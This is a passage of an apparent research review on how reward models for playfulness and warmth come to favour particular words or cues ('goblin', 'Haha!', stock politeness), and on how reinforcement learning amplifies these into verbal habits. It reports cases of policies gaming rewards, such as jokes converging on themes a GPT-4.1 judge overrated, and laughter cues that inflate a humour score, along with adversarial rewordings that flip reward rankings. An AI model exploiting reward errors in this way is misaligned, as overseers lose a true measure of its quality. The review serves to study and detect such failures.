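Average miscalibration fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and almost all of the gain came from jargon and vagueness. The intervals for the other three features include zero, so chance could explain those changes. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly moved. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell further, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The models therefore moved closer to people in how often they chose each feature, but improved less at choosing the same replies as people.

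This may be partly because the feature always appeared in the losing reply of the new pairs, so the models could lower their error by penalising it everywhere. Before retraining, they favoured lists about as much as people did, and afterwards they favoured them less. Retraining a playfulness reward model on pairs whose losing replies had the word "raccoon" added could likewise teach it to penalise the word even in a joke that depends on it.

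## What probing reveals about the words reward models favour

A researcher can add jargon to a reply and see whether its score changes, but only after suspecting that jargon matters. Nobody would think to test whether a reward model favours mentions of raccoons before raccoons had turned up in a model's replies. Several other methods look for favoured words or patterns without the researcher guessing them first.

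### Scoring every token

The most direct method is to score every possible one-word answer to a question. Christian and colleagues did this for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", using ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all derived from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama about 128,000, few enough for a computer to score each one as a complete answer and rank them all.

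The two smallest models came from the same developer but scored different words highest. The Gemma model's top two words were "LOVE" (4.56) and "felicity" (4.47). It also scored "sonder" (4.22) above "wonder" and "hope". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama model's top word was "freedom" (3.36). Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of code, while the Gemma model's went to slurs, profanities and words for violence.

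The researchers also had all ten models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, meaning they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The average between a model and the human visitors was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. A word that one reward model favours may therefore get an ordinary score from another.

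"Love" is a sensible answer when the question is what the greatest thing ever is, so its high score doesn't make it a lexical proxy. A word is more likely to be a proxy if it scores well whatever the question. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead, negative words rose in the rankings, as they should, but "sonder" scored highly on both questions. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers to both. The researchers suggest that words for minority groups score badly because they appear disproportionately often in the unsafe replies that raters reject.

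Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Because common words tend to be more positive, the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for each word's sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

| Question | Before controlling for sentiment | After controlling for sentiment |
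|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment explains much of the effect for "best" but not for "worst". The researchers suspect the remaining preference comes from the underlying language models, which learned to give common words a high probability.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the goblin case, because a reward that overvalues common words should discourage "goblin" and "gremlin". But the preference is only an average over many words, and "felicity" and "sonder" scored near the top despite being rare. Scores also depend on the question asked. People tend to find rare words funnier, so a reward for playfulness might well learn to favour them even if a general reward model does not.

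There are too many possible longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues started from a string such as "x x x" and repeatedly swapped tokens, using the reward model's gradients to find swaps likely to raise the score. For the small Gemma model, this search found "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text. It scored 9.05, nearly 4.5 points more than "LOVE" alone. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference would give the version with asterisks about a 99% chance of beating the plain word. When the researchers dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, one of the highest-scoring strings ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

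Training can only reinforce what a policy writes, and a policy might never write a garbled sign-off like "Cheers friend!", even though it looks like a cue for warmth. One-word answers contain no joke or advice to hold fixed while the word changes, so they cannot show what "love" would add to an otherwise identical reply.

### Preferences inherited from the language model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated why the Gemma model favoured "love" and the Llama model "freedom". They scored the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, using words that experts had sorted into two groups. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships and are the closest thing in this research to a vocabulary of warmth. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals.

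When the question was positive, the Gemma models ranked communion words higher and agency words lower than the Llama models did. The Gemma models' top ten tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

This difference appeared again when the researchers trained new reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same preference data with the same settings, so the raters were not its source. It was widest at the start of training, then narrowed and levelled off about a third of the way through. It was also present in the probabilities that the original language models gave to the same words before any reward training.

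A reward model can therefore favour a warm word that neither its raters nor its preference data favoured. More data can gradually override this kind of preference, because the new labels do not contain it. In these experiments, overcoming the difference between Gemma and Llama took at least about 100,000 preference pairs. A developer is likely to have far fewer labels for playfulness than for general quality, so inherited associations may matter more in a trait reward.

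The same study offers a way to estimate a reward from two language models when the reward itself is unavailable. Suppose that training with a KL penalty has raised a word's probability from p to q. In theory, the reward for the word is then proportional to ln(q/p), plus a constant that is the same for every word. In practice, this estimate gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weight it by the word's average probability:

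weighted score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

To check the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to use ten words about authority more often. The score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

The weighting could, however, hide rare words whose probability rises sharply. In an invented example, training raises the probability of "goblin" from 0.001 to 0.004 and that of "love" from 0.2 to 0.3. The weighted score is about 0.0035 for "goblin" and about 0.10 for "love", some 29 times as much, although the probability of "goblin" has quadrupled and that of "love" has grown by only half. Examining the unweighted ratio as well would help to find rare proxies, perhaps after excluding words below some minimum probability.

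### Splitting internal activity into features

Other researchers look inside the reward model. At each token, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers, h, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a longer one, z, in which most entries are zero. Its designers hope that each entry, or feature, will correspond to one recognisable thing. The network computes

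z = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Vz + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising the total size of z. A researcher can then see which features a reply activates, switch one off and check how the reward changes.

In an early attempt in 2024, researchers probed a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Several of its features responded to "Thank you. No problem!", and adding those words to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the reward. Switching the features off removed much of the increase, though usually not all. The phrase did not make the answer more correct, so this is a good example of reward for stock politeness. But the search covered only the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest differences in reward, so it cannot show how common such phrases are.

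*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies pairs of replies that a reward model ranks correctly at first but wrongly after small changes. In one procedure, GPT-4o repeatedly paraphrased the words that most affected each score until the ranking flipped. In another, the researchers added a warning that the better reply "may be harmful or misleading" and an assurance that the worse one was helpful and safe. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the flipped pairs from the originals.

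A classifier using the raw activity of one 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 50.9% of the time for paraphrased pairs on a harmlessness dataset, barely better than guessing. With sparse features, it was right 94.6% of the time. For the added phrases, switching from raw activity to sparse features raised accuracy from 68.9% to 93.9%.

Detecting a flip was easier than repairing it. The researchers trained a correction that adjusted the reward using the sparse features. On the same model and dataset, it restored the right ranking in 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the paraphrased ones. When they traced the effect to individual tokens, the added phrases stood out, while the influence of the paraphrases was spread over many words. A fixed phrase such as "I'm so glad you reached out" may therefore be easier to find and correct than generally gushing wording.

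The researchers searched for rewordings that would flip a ranking, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary rewording does so. Some of the rewordings also changed more than the wording. In one example, a reply to someone who drank to feel better began by saying that alcohol sounded like a way to calm down. The paraphrase began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". Many readers would find that less caring, in which case a good reward model for warmth should give it a lower score. The researchers assumed that people would still prefer the same reply after the rewording, but this is harder to guarantee for warmth than for a date or the name of a state.

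Researchers who know that a feature affects the reward still have to work out what it represents. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) had GPT-4o describe features from the texts that activated them. *SparseRM* (2025) lists a feature described as "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" among the ten most useful for separating truthful answers from false ones. A feature like this could help to test a playfulness reward, but its description might be too broad. The feature may respond to the word "kidding" and miss jokes that contain no such word.

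### Recovering a rubric

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), an OpenAI method for describing a reward model's preferences in ordinary language. A language model writes many candidate rubrics, and an LLM judge uses each one to compare pairs of replies. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write rubrics that make the judge agree with the reward model. The language model also gets feedback on its earlier attempts.

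ARGO compares probabilities as well as winners. It looks for the rubric that minimises

average of KL(reward model's probabilities, judge's probabilities)

over the preference pairs. KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. If the reward model gives the first reply an 80% chance of winning, a judge that also says 80% adds nothing to the total. One that says 60% adds 0.09, and one that says 30% adds 0.53.

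Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups, one resembling ChatGPT's ordinary users and the other made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. A top rubric for the ordinary users favoured replies that match the user's tone, affirm their sentiment and use "warm or confident language". It also rated concrete output highly, even with "minor inaccuracies". A top rubric for the experts included a warning against "stylistic over-validation that doesn't fit the context".

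The contrast suggests that asking different people can change how much a reward model favours warm language. But the two groups also saw different prompts and replies, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the difference.

For the ordinary users, rubrics learned from the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics learned from the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. Elsewhere in the study, they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, which would favour rubrics learned from its labels. The higher figure therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that those rubrics describe the users better.

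Even at 76% agreement, the judge and the reward model differ on about a quarter of pairs, and lexical proxies could easily explain some of those disagreements. If a reward model gives points for "I'm so glad you reached out", a rubric that asks for warm language will match its choices whenever the phrase appears in a warm reply, and will fail only when the phrase appears in a cold one. ARGO would then report that the reward model favours warmth when it had only learned to favour the phrase. Adding the phrase to cold replies, and scoring them with both the reward model and the judge, would show which of the two it had learned.

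### Searching the preference data

In the last method, from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads examples without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers then test whether the pattern predicts the labels in one part of the data, and keep it only if the result holds in another part.

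The odds ratio measures the strength of a pattern. It is the odds that a reply with the pattern was chosen, divided by the odds for a reply without it. In maths problems, for example, half of the replies containing "step by step" were chosen, and the odds ratio was 3.75, which implies that only about 21% of the replies without the phrase were chosen.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models. The table lists some of the patterns closest to words or stock phrases, including two that were associated with rejection.

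| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the reply | Goes with | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | An apology, such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92% |
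| Ties | The name of a Harry Potter house | Chosen | 3.60 | 53% |
| Factuality | "known", "renowned", "famous" or "notable" | Rejected | 1.56 | 80% |

The figure of 161 is less alarming than it looks. If every reply with the pattern was chosen, the ordinary odds ratio would be infinite, so the exact number must depend on rounding or a statistical correction. When someone asks for another person's private details, refusing is usually the right answer, so the refusal phrase is part of what makes the reply good. The maths phrase is a better candidate for a spurious feature, because offering to go step by step does not make a solution correct. The phrase may just be a habit of a model that was good at maths.

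This search did not use a reward model, so the odds ratios show what a model could learn from such data, not what any model has learned. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava found that words such as "excellent" and "stupid" predicted whether a film review was favourable, with average odds ratios of about 5. Yet when they edited out the patterns they could test, the language model BERT's predictions changed by less than one percentage point on average, apparently because the rest of the review contained enough information.

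By contrast, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, similar edits showed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. Two models trained on the same data can therefore pick up different shortcuts, so finding out whether a reward model uses a word requires testing that model.

*UNMASK* could also miss a rare word such as "goblin". The language model that proposes patterns sees the data in small batches, where a rare word may not recur often enough for the model to propose it. A pattern must also appear in a minimum number of examples to pass the statistical test. OpenAI's researchers avoided this problem in their goblin audit because they already knew which words to look for.

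### A probe for playfulness or warmth

None of these studies tests a reward specifically for playfulness or warmth. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, covers seven preset attributes, which include emoji and exclamation marks but neither trait. *RewardExplainer* found six possible ways of exploiting a reward model from only 50 pairs of replies, but it did not examine what that model scores as playful. Some humour experiments add laughter to a reply and rescore it, which tests a single cue.

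A fuller probe could combine the methods by training two reward models from the same language model and the same pairs of replies. Raters would choose the more playful reply for one model and the better reply for the other. A bonus for "raccoon" that appeared only in the playfulness model would have to come from the playfulness labels or from what that model learned from them. A bonus that appeared in both might come from the original language model.

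Next, they would collect 200 replies, half of them joking and half plain, each with a gap for a noun, such as "every ___ gets some rest". They could fill each gap with about 5,000 words from the humour norms, adding "goblin", "gremlin" and other creatures if the norms lacked them. That makes about a million scores per model. With so many words, some will score high by chance, so the researchers should pick candidates using half of the replies and confirm them on the other half.

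People would then compare the versions with and without each candidate word, without knowing which word was under test. If h is the share who find the version with the word more playful, the unexplained part of the bonus is

excess = (score with the word − score without it) − ln(h / (1 − h))

Suppose "raccoon" adds 0.8 points to the reward. If 69% of people find the raccoon version more playful, the excess is zero and the reward matches their judgement. If only 52% do, the excess is 0.72, and "raccoon" is a lexical proxy. For an LLM judge that only picks winners, researchers could directly compare how often the judge and people choose the raccoon version.

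The researchers also need to check that the probe can find a proxy at all. As in the test with authority words, they could train a third reward model on data in which an arbitrary word, such as "teaspoon", appears mostly in winning replies. If the probe missed "teaspoon", its failure to find other proxies would be weak evidence that there are none. They could also look for a joking feature like the one in *SparseRM* and see whether "goblin" activates it in a plain reply about tax forms. If it does, the model's representation of playfulness itself depends on the word, and better labels for playful replies might not be enough to separate the word from the trait.

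OpenAI could run much of this probing on the Nerdy reward, if it has kept a copy. Scoring "pigeon", "ogre" and "raccoon" alongside "goblin" would show whether the reward favoured creatures in general or only one or two words.

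## How training turns a small preference for a word into a habit

Raters had only a modest preference for "raccoon", choosing the reply with the word 60% of the time, so the reward model adds 0.405 points for it. Reinforcement learning can still put the word into almost every reply. How often the word appears depends largely on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

### What the penalty allows

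To compute the penalty, developers take the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities, then average it over the replies that the new policy writes. Training maximises

average reward − b × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

where b is the strength of the penalty. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of reply on which the reward model was trained. Without it, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit the reward model's errors.

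At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total. The quantity reward − b × ln(new probability / old probability) must therefore be the same for every reply, which gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / b)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this is the only optimum.

If replies with and without "raccoon" earn the same rewards apart from the bonus, training multiplies the odds of the word by exp(0.405 / b). This factor equals 1.5 raised to the power 1/b, because 0.405 is the logarithm of the raters' odds, 1.5. The table shows the result for a word that appears in 1% of replies before training.

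| Penalty strength (b) | Factor applied to the odds | Replies with the word after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 97% |

When the penalty weight b is 1, training multiplies the odds of the word by the raters' odds. Any further increase comes from weakening the penalty by lowering b, and halving b squares the factor.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests values of b from 0.001 to 0.3, so 0.1 and 0.05 are not unusual. But doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b, so values of b are hard to compare between projects with different reward scales.

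The formula also describes where training would end up if it ran long enough. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that developers rarely train to that point, so a policy usually stays fairly close to its start even without an explicit penalty. Its outputs may still become less varied for as long as training continues. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without a penalty the variety of a model's outputs declined continuously.

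The result depends heavily on the assumption that the replies are otherwise rewarded alike. If another part of the reward takes off 0.2 points for an odd word, the net bonus is 0.205, and with b at 0.1 the word appears in only 7% of replies. If it takes off 0.5 points, the word becomes rarer than it was before training. Learning to write better jokes does not displace the word as long as the bonus applies to jokes too, because a good joke with a raccoon still outscores the same joke without one.

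### Why the reward does not correct the habit

The reward scores each reply separately, so the word "raccoon" adds the same 0.405 points the thousandth time as it did the first. Someone who reads 50 replies per session would see the word about once every two sessions if it appeared in 1% of replies, but about 18 times per session if it appeared in 37%. Gizmodo reports that by March 2026 some users were complaining that "goblin" turned up in "almost every conversation".

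*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with training for creativity. An idea stops being novel once the model has used it, but rewarding the idea makes the model use it again. In the paper's experiments, giving a directly trained model more training samples sometimes made it less creative.

Many training algorithms do compare replies, but only replies to the same prompt. A common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several replies to a prompt and computes

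advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that eight replies in a group differ in reward only because one contains "raccoon". That reply has an advantage of about 2.6 whether the bonus for the word is 0.405 or 0.04, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the size of the bonus. A tiny preference can therefore affect training as much as a large one when nothing else separates the replies. Once all eight contain the word, the bonus no longer affects the advantages, so training stops encouraging the word, but nothing reduces its use.

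Developers sometimes add a reward for diversity. The two existing methods that Albalak and colleagues use for comparison reward a reply for differing from the others in its group. A policy could satisfy both methods by giving eight quite different replies to each prompt, yet still mention a raccoon for every prompt. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) compared outputs over time, penalising research ideas for sharing words with those from the previous pass through the training data. That penalty compares only two passes, whereas users may notice a habit over months.

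### How reused replies carry the habit forward

OpenAI attributes the spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy prompt partly to developers reusing a model's replies as training examples. Suppose a policy has learned to use "raccoon" in 37% of its replies, and developers fine-tune the next model only on that policy's replies. If the new model imitates them accurately, it starts at 37%. The KL penalty now measures distance from this new starting point, so it no longer penalises the earlier increase. Another round of training with the same reward, and b again at 0.1, multiplies the odds by 58 a second time and raises the share of replies containing the word to 97%.

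Developers would normally mix in other examples. If the raccoon-heavy replies make up 10% of the data and the word appears in 1% of the rest, the next model starts out using it in 4.6% of replies. Training with the same reward then raises that to 74%. If the model learns the average rate for every setting, it will also use the word in 4.6% of ordinary replies, where nobody has rewarded it.

Selecting the examples a model imitates can increase the word's share, though accurate imitation alone does not. If 37% of replies contain the word, developers keep the higher-scoring reply from each pair, and the reply with the word wins 60% of the pairs in which only one has it, then 42% of the selected replies will contain it. OpenAI notes that developers may also reuse outputs as preference data, which is another way the word can affect later rewards.

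Some kinds of self-training amplify common outputs even when the alternatives earn the same reward. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is shown one of the model's correct answers as an example. Common answers are more likely to be used as the example, and the copy favours answers similar to it. In a simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, the model ended up using only the group it had slightly favoured at the start, however strong the penalty was. When trained using GRPO with a KL penalty, it kept using both. The study concerned kinds of solution rather than particular words, but a stock phrase could spread in the same way.

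### Evidence from overused words

Most of the evidence on amplification concerns general vocabulary. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words, but the results were inconclusive. People were less likely to choose abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with chatbots, and had no clear preference about the other words.

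Their 2025 follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts. Meta had trained the Instruct version on instructions and preferences, while the Base version had only learned to continue text. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's output and 51.4 times in Instruct's. The lower figure probably represents a single occurrence, so the published increase of 8,342% is very imprecise. But the pattern was broad, with Instruct using 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of those more than the human authors did.

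In the accompanying experiment, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, which is a lead of only 0.096 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. With b at 0.02, that lead would still multiply the odds by about 120, enough to account for an increase as steep as that of "nuanced".

The experiment does not show that this happened. The 0.096 points apply to a whole set of words, and in pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. These raters therefore seem to have disliked the word that increased most. The overall preference is also uncertain. The paper's regression, which accounts for each person rating up to 20 pairs, implies a 95% confidence interval of 49.3% to 55.5%, so the raters may have had no preference.

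*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tracked the Mandarin construction for "not X, but Y" through several stages of training. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. In all five families of open models examined, the construction was more common after SFT than before. It rose again in the two families that had a version trained on preference pairs with DPO.

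Preferred replies in two public datasets were also 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain the construction than rejected ones. If those margins were the odds of winning under a reward model, training with b at 0.1 would multiply the construction's odds by about 4 and 10. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, favoured answers with the construction over versions that kept only Y, and its preference was about equally strong whether or not the context called for the contrast.

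These results fit the amplification account, but Peng and colleagues did not retrain any models to test it. Most of the open models still used the construction less than people did, with ten of the 12 versions using it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in the human texts. Training increased its use in those models, but not enough for a reader to call it a tic.

In the October 2026 version of their review, Wu and colleagues consider preference training a plausible contributor to overused vocabulary but the mechanism unsettled. Their view seems right for words like "delve". The case that training contributed to the overuse of "goblin" is stronger, because OpenAI could examine the reward itself.

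### Other sources of the same habit

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model learned the word from its original training text. Juzek and Ward found that their 21 words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which counts against this explanation for early models, though it may be more plausible for later ones. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research that found a rise in "delve" and "meticulous" in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Juzek told the institute that such influence is hard to prove. But if people do pick up these words, or publish text that a chatbot wrote, new models will encounter the words more often before any reward training.

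System prompts can produce a habit without any change to the model. OpenAI says the Nerdy prompt partly explained why the replies were quirky. A prompt can also combine with a reward. If asking for a playful mentor raises the use of "raccoon" from 1% to 5% before training, the same bonus with b at 0.1 raises it to 75%, compared with 37% when starting from 1%. Testing the model without the prompt after training shows how much of the habit it has learned.

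A model can also acquire habits by imitating other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of replies at each stage of training in Olmo 3, an open family of models. The Think version lost 62% of its original variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when it imitated about 2.3 million examples from two other models. Preference training removed only another 4%. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

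Imitation can therefore make replies much more alike before any reward is involved. But Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of words and phrases mostly stayed stable or increased. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The study provides little direct evidence that imitation leads to overused words. Even where a model copied a word from another model, the other model might have learned it from a reward.

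In extreme cases, preference training can promote a word that nobody preferred. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama 2 to rank descriptions of driving decisions. The model picked the best of four descriptions 99.5% of the time on new examples, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt". Training had shifted the model's internal state in the same direction for good and bad replies. This shift raised the probability of "textt" everywhere but hardly changed the loss, which depends on the difference between the replies' scores.

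Some form of this happened in 14 of 17 base models, two of which cycled through forms of "crash" or "collision". Standard DPO did not cause it. This is much cruder than a verbal tic, since these models could no longer write normally. Still, an overused word does not prove that the reward favoured it.

Counting how often the model uses the word before and after each stage of training, with and without the system prompt, would narrow down the source of the habit. Peng and colleagues propose a more decisive experiment for the expression they study. Researchers would start from the same fine-tuned model, edit only the preference pairs that contain the expression, and repeat the training several times with everything else unchanged. If the habit weakened consistently, the preferences in those pairs must have contributed to it. If it persisted, the starting model or the training method would be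 the more likely source.

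## Experiments that use funniness as a reward

Humour is a useful test case because several researchers have used funniness as a reward. They can check which words the reward favours and then see whether the trained model uses them. The most detailed test is *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026), where the goal was a model that could be good-humoured in ordinary conversation.

### Rewarding predicted laughter

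In Larson's setup, the policy talks to a partner model while they share an office task, such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes jokes, teases or complains. The policy is told only to reply naturally in a sentence or two. After each reply, a third model, the audience, continues the conversation as another participant. The humour reward depends on the probability that the audience's response begins with laughter, so no person has to rate the jokes.

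Larson measures this probability on a logarithmic scale in nats, where a rise of 1 nat multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.72. If L is the log-probability of laughter after a turn, then

humour score = average over turns of max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4

In the first run's evaluation, L averaged about −14.3, which corresponds to a roughly one in 1.6 million chance of laughter. The reward therefore mostly compares very small probabilities.

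Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised L by an average of 6.36 nats across 500 conversations, multiplying the probability of laughter by nearly 600. A laughing emoji added 5.75 nats, a factor of about 310. "Nice!" added 1.19 nats, a factor of 3.3, while "Okay." had almost no effect. This is a substitution test, and "Haha!" is a lexical proxy unless it makes the reply funnier. It can hardly make a dull remark hundreds of times funnier, though Larson says laughter may add to people's amusement and did not test whether it does.

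The first countermeasure removed laughter from the policy's replies before the audience model scored them. The partner's laughter still raised the policy's humour score, because a model is more likely to write laughter when it continues a conversation in which someone has already laughed. The increase was 0.10, or about 1.9 nats, on turns that followed a partner's laugh. Larson therefore removed both speakers' laughter from the copy used for scoring and left the conversation unchanged.

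Larson tested 14 laughter cues against this version. Nine of them, including "lol", "heh" and "lmfao", lost almost all their effect. The filter missed three emoji and the emoticon "xD", which still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats. It only partly caught "(laughs)", whose bonus fell from 7.11 to 2.06 nats. A laughter filter also cannot catch words like "Nice!", which are only associated with a good mood.

Larson also tried to reward surprise directly. A model predicted an ordinary next reply and then one with a twist. The actual reply passed if its embedding was far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the twist. Of 50 witty replies, 12 passed, but so did 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled into nonsense. The AUC, the chance that a random witty reply scores above a random shuffled one, was 0.511. Guessing would give 0.5.

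A fluency check perfectly separated the shuffled replies from real text in this set. But when Larson combined the two tests, they also rejected some witty replies and failed other checks, so Larson never trained a model on them. Although the surprise reward did not depend on particular words, it still failed to measure humour.

### What the policy learned

Larson trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO in three runs of 200 steps, each starting from the previous run's model. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The adapter's rank, which limits how complex its changes can be, was 32 in the first two runs and 128 in the third. Larson removed laughter from both speakers' text only in the third run.

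The humour score rose by 0.0092 in the third run's main evaluation, short of the target of 0.015 that Larson had set in advance. Two repeat evaluations with new conversations showed gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086. Pooling all three gives a gain of about 0.011, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.006 to 0.016. The policy probably improved on this measure, but the pooled gain is only about a 22% increase in the typical probability of laughter.

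The policy could have reached the target just by using an emoji that the filter missed. One such emoji in one turn of a ten-turn conversation would add about 0.024 to 0.030 to the humour score. But Larson found no strategic use of the missed cues in roughly 150,000 of the policy's turns. The most common cue appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 turns, and the others no more than twice. The search did not cover "Nice!", so the policy may have used that more often.

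This result counts against the idea that a reward with lexical proxies must lead to collapse. It probably has at least two causes. The policy seldom wrote the missed cues, so training had few chances to reinforce them. The humour score also varied for many reasons unrelated to the policy's wording, so the bonus for a word had less influence on training. In records from 12,800 training conversations, measured features of the policy's own text explained only 1.2% of the variation in humour scores within groups of rollouts, and adding features of the partner's text and the rest of the conversation raised this to 10%.

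Even with small adapters and short runs, training raised the policy's combined score by 0.0903 in the main evaluation. This score covers humour, staying on topic, avoiding repetition and passing format checks. The number of conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. Under the score's formula, the humour gain can account for only about 0.003 of the rise, so the policy evidently learned to avoid failures more easily than to be funny.

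But the runs total only 600 steps, and in a longer run the policy might eventually write a missed emoji often enough to learn its value. The runs also don't show whether training all the weights would make a difference. Larson changed the adapter's rank, the training data and the scoring between runs, so even the effect of the larger adapter is unclear. A stronger test would be to first teach the policy to use "xD" in, say, 5% of its replies and then see whether the reward increased that share.

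### Jokes written to please GPT-4.1

A 2025 blog experiment, which Larson cites as a precedent, rewarded Qwen3-8B only for writing jokes. It used GRPO to train the model on scores that GPT-4.1 gave the jokes.

The experimenters first asked GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen soon began recycling classic jokes. They then switched to a detailed rubric that also gave points for originality. Qwen then wrote absurd scenes and began adding "bonus jokes" at the end. GPT-4.1 gave one joke, whose bonus featured a tiny alien spaceship, 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The experimenters thought these scores were too high.

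For the third reward, GPT-4.1 scored only humour but was instructed to take originality into account. One of the two top-scoring jokes involved a timeshare in hell. GPT-4.1 seemed to score jokes about people being swindled by the devil so highly that the experimenters restarted training from an earlier version of the model being trained. After a few more hours, the top-scoring joke started with a cat and a laser pointer and moved on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice forming a union.

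In each case the scores rose, but the experimenters did not find the jokes any funnier. The jokes converged on formats and themes more than on single words, much as OpenAI's models mentioned raccoons and pigeons as well as goblins. However, the experimenters did not count how often any theme appeared before and after training. One reader suggested that Qwen might simply tend to joke about hell and cats, in which case GPT-4.1 may not have particularly favoured either.

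The readers' tests showed how much an LLM judge's score can depend on the prompt. One reader asked Claude 3.7 to rate the winning joke and got 6 out of 10, with a confused explanation of why it was funny. When the reader warned that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, the rating fell to 3 and Claude correctly criticised the joke as disjointed. Another reader got the same criticism with a rating of 7, so a judge can recognise that a joke is incoherent and still give it a high score.

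### Rewards learned from cartoon captions

The largest source of human ratings for this purpose is *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and others rate them as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions. They trained a reward model on pairs of captions with clearly different ratings and used it for reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several captions and the reward model picks the best. They also tried DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs.

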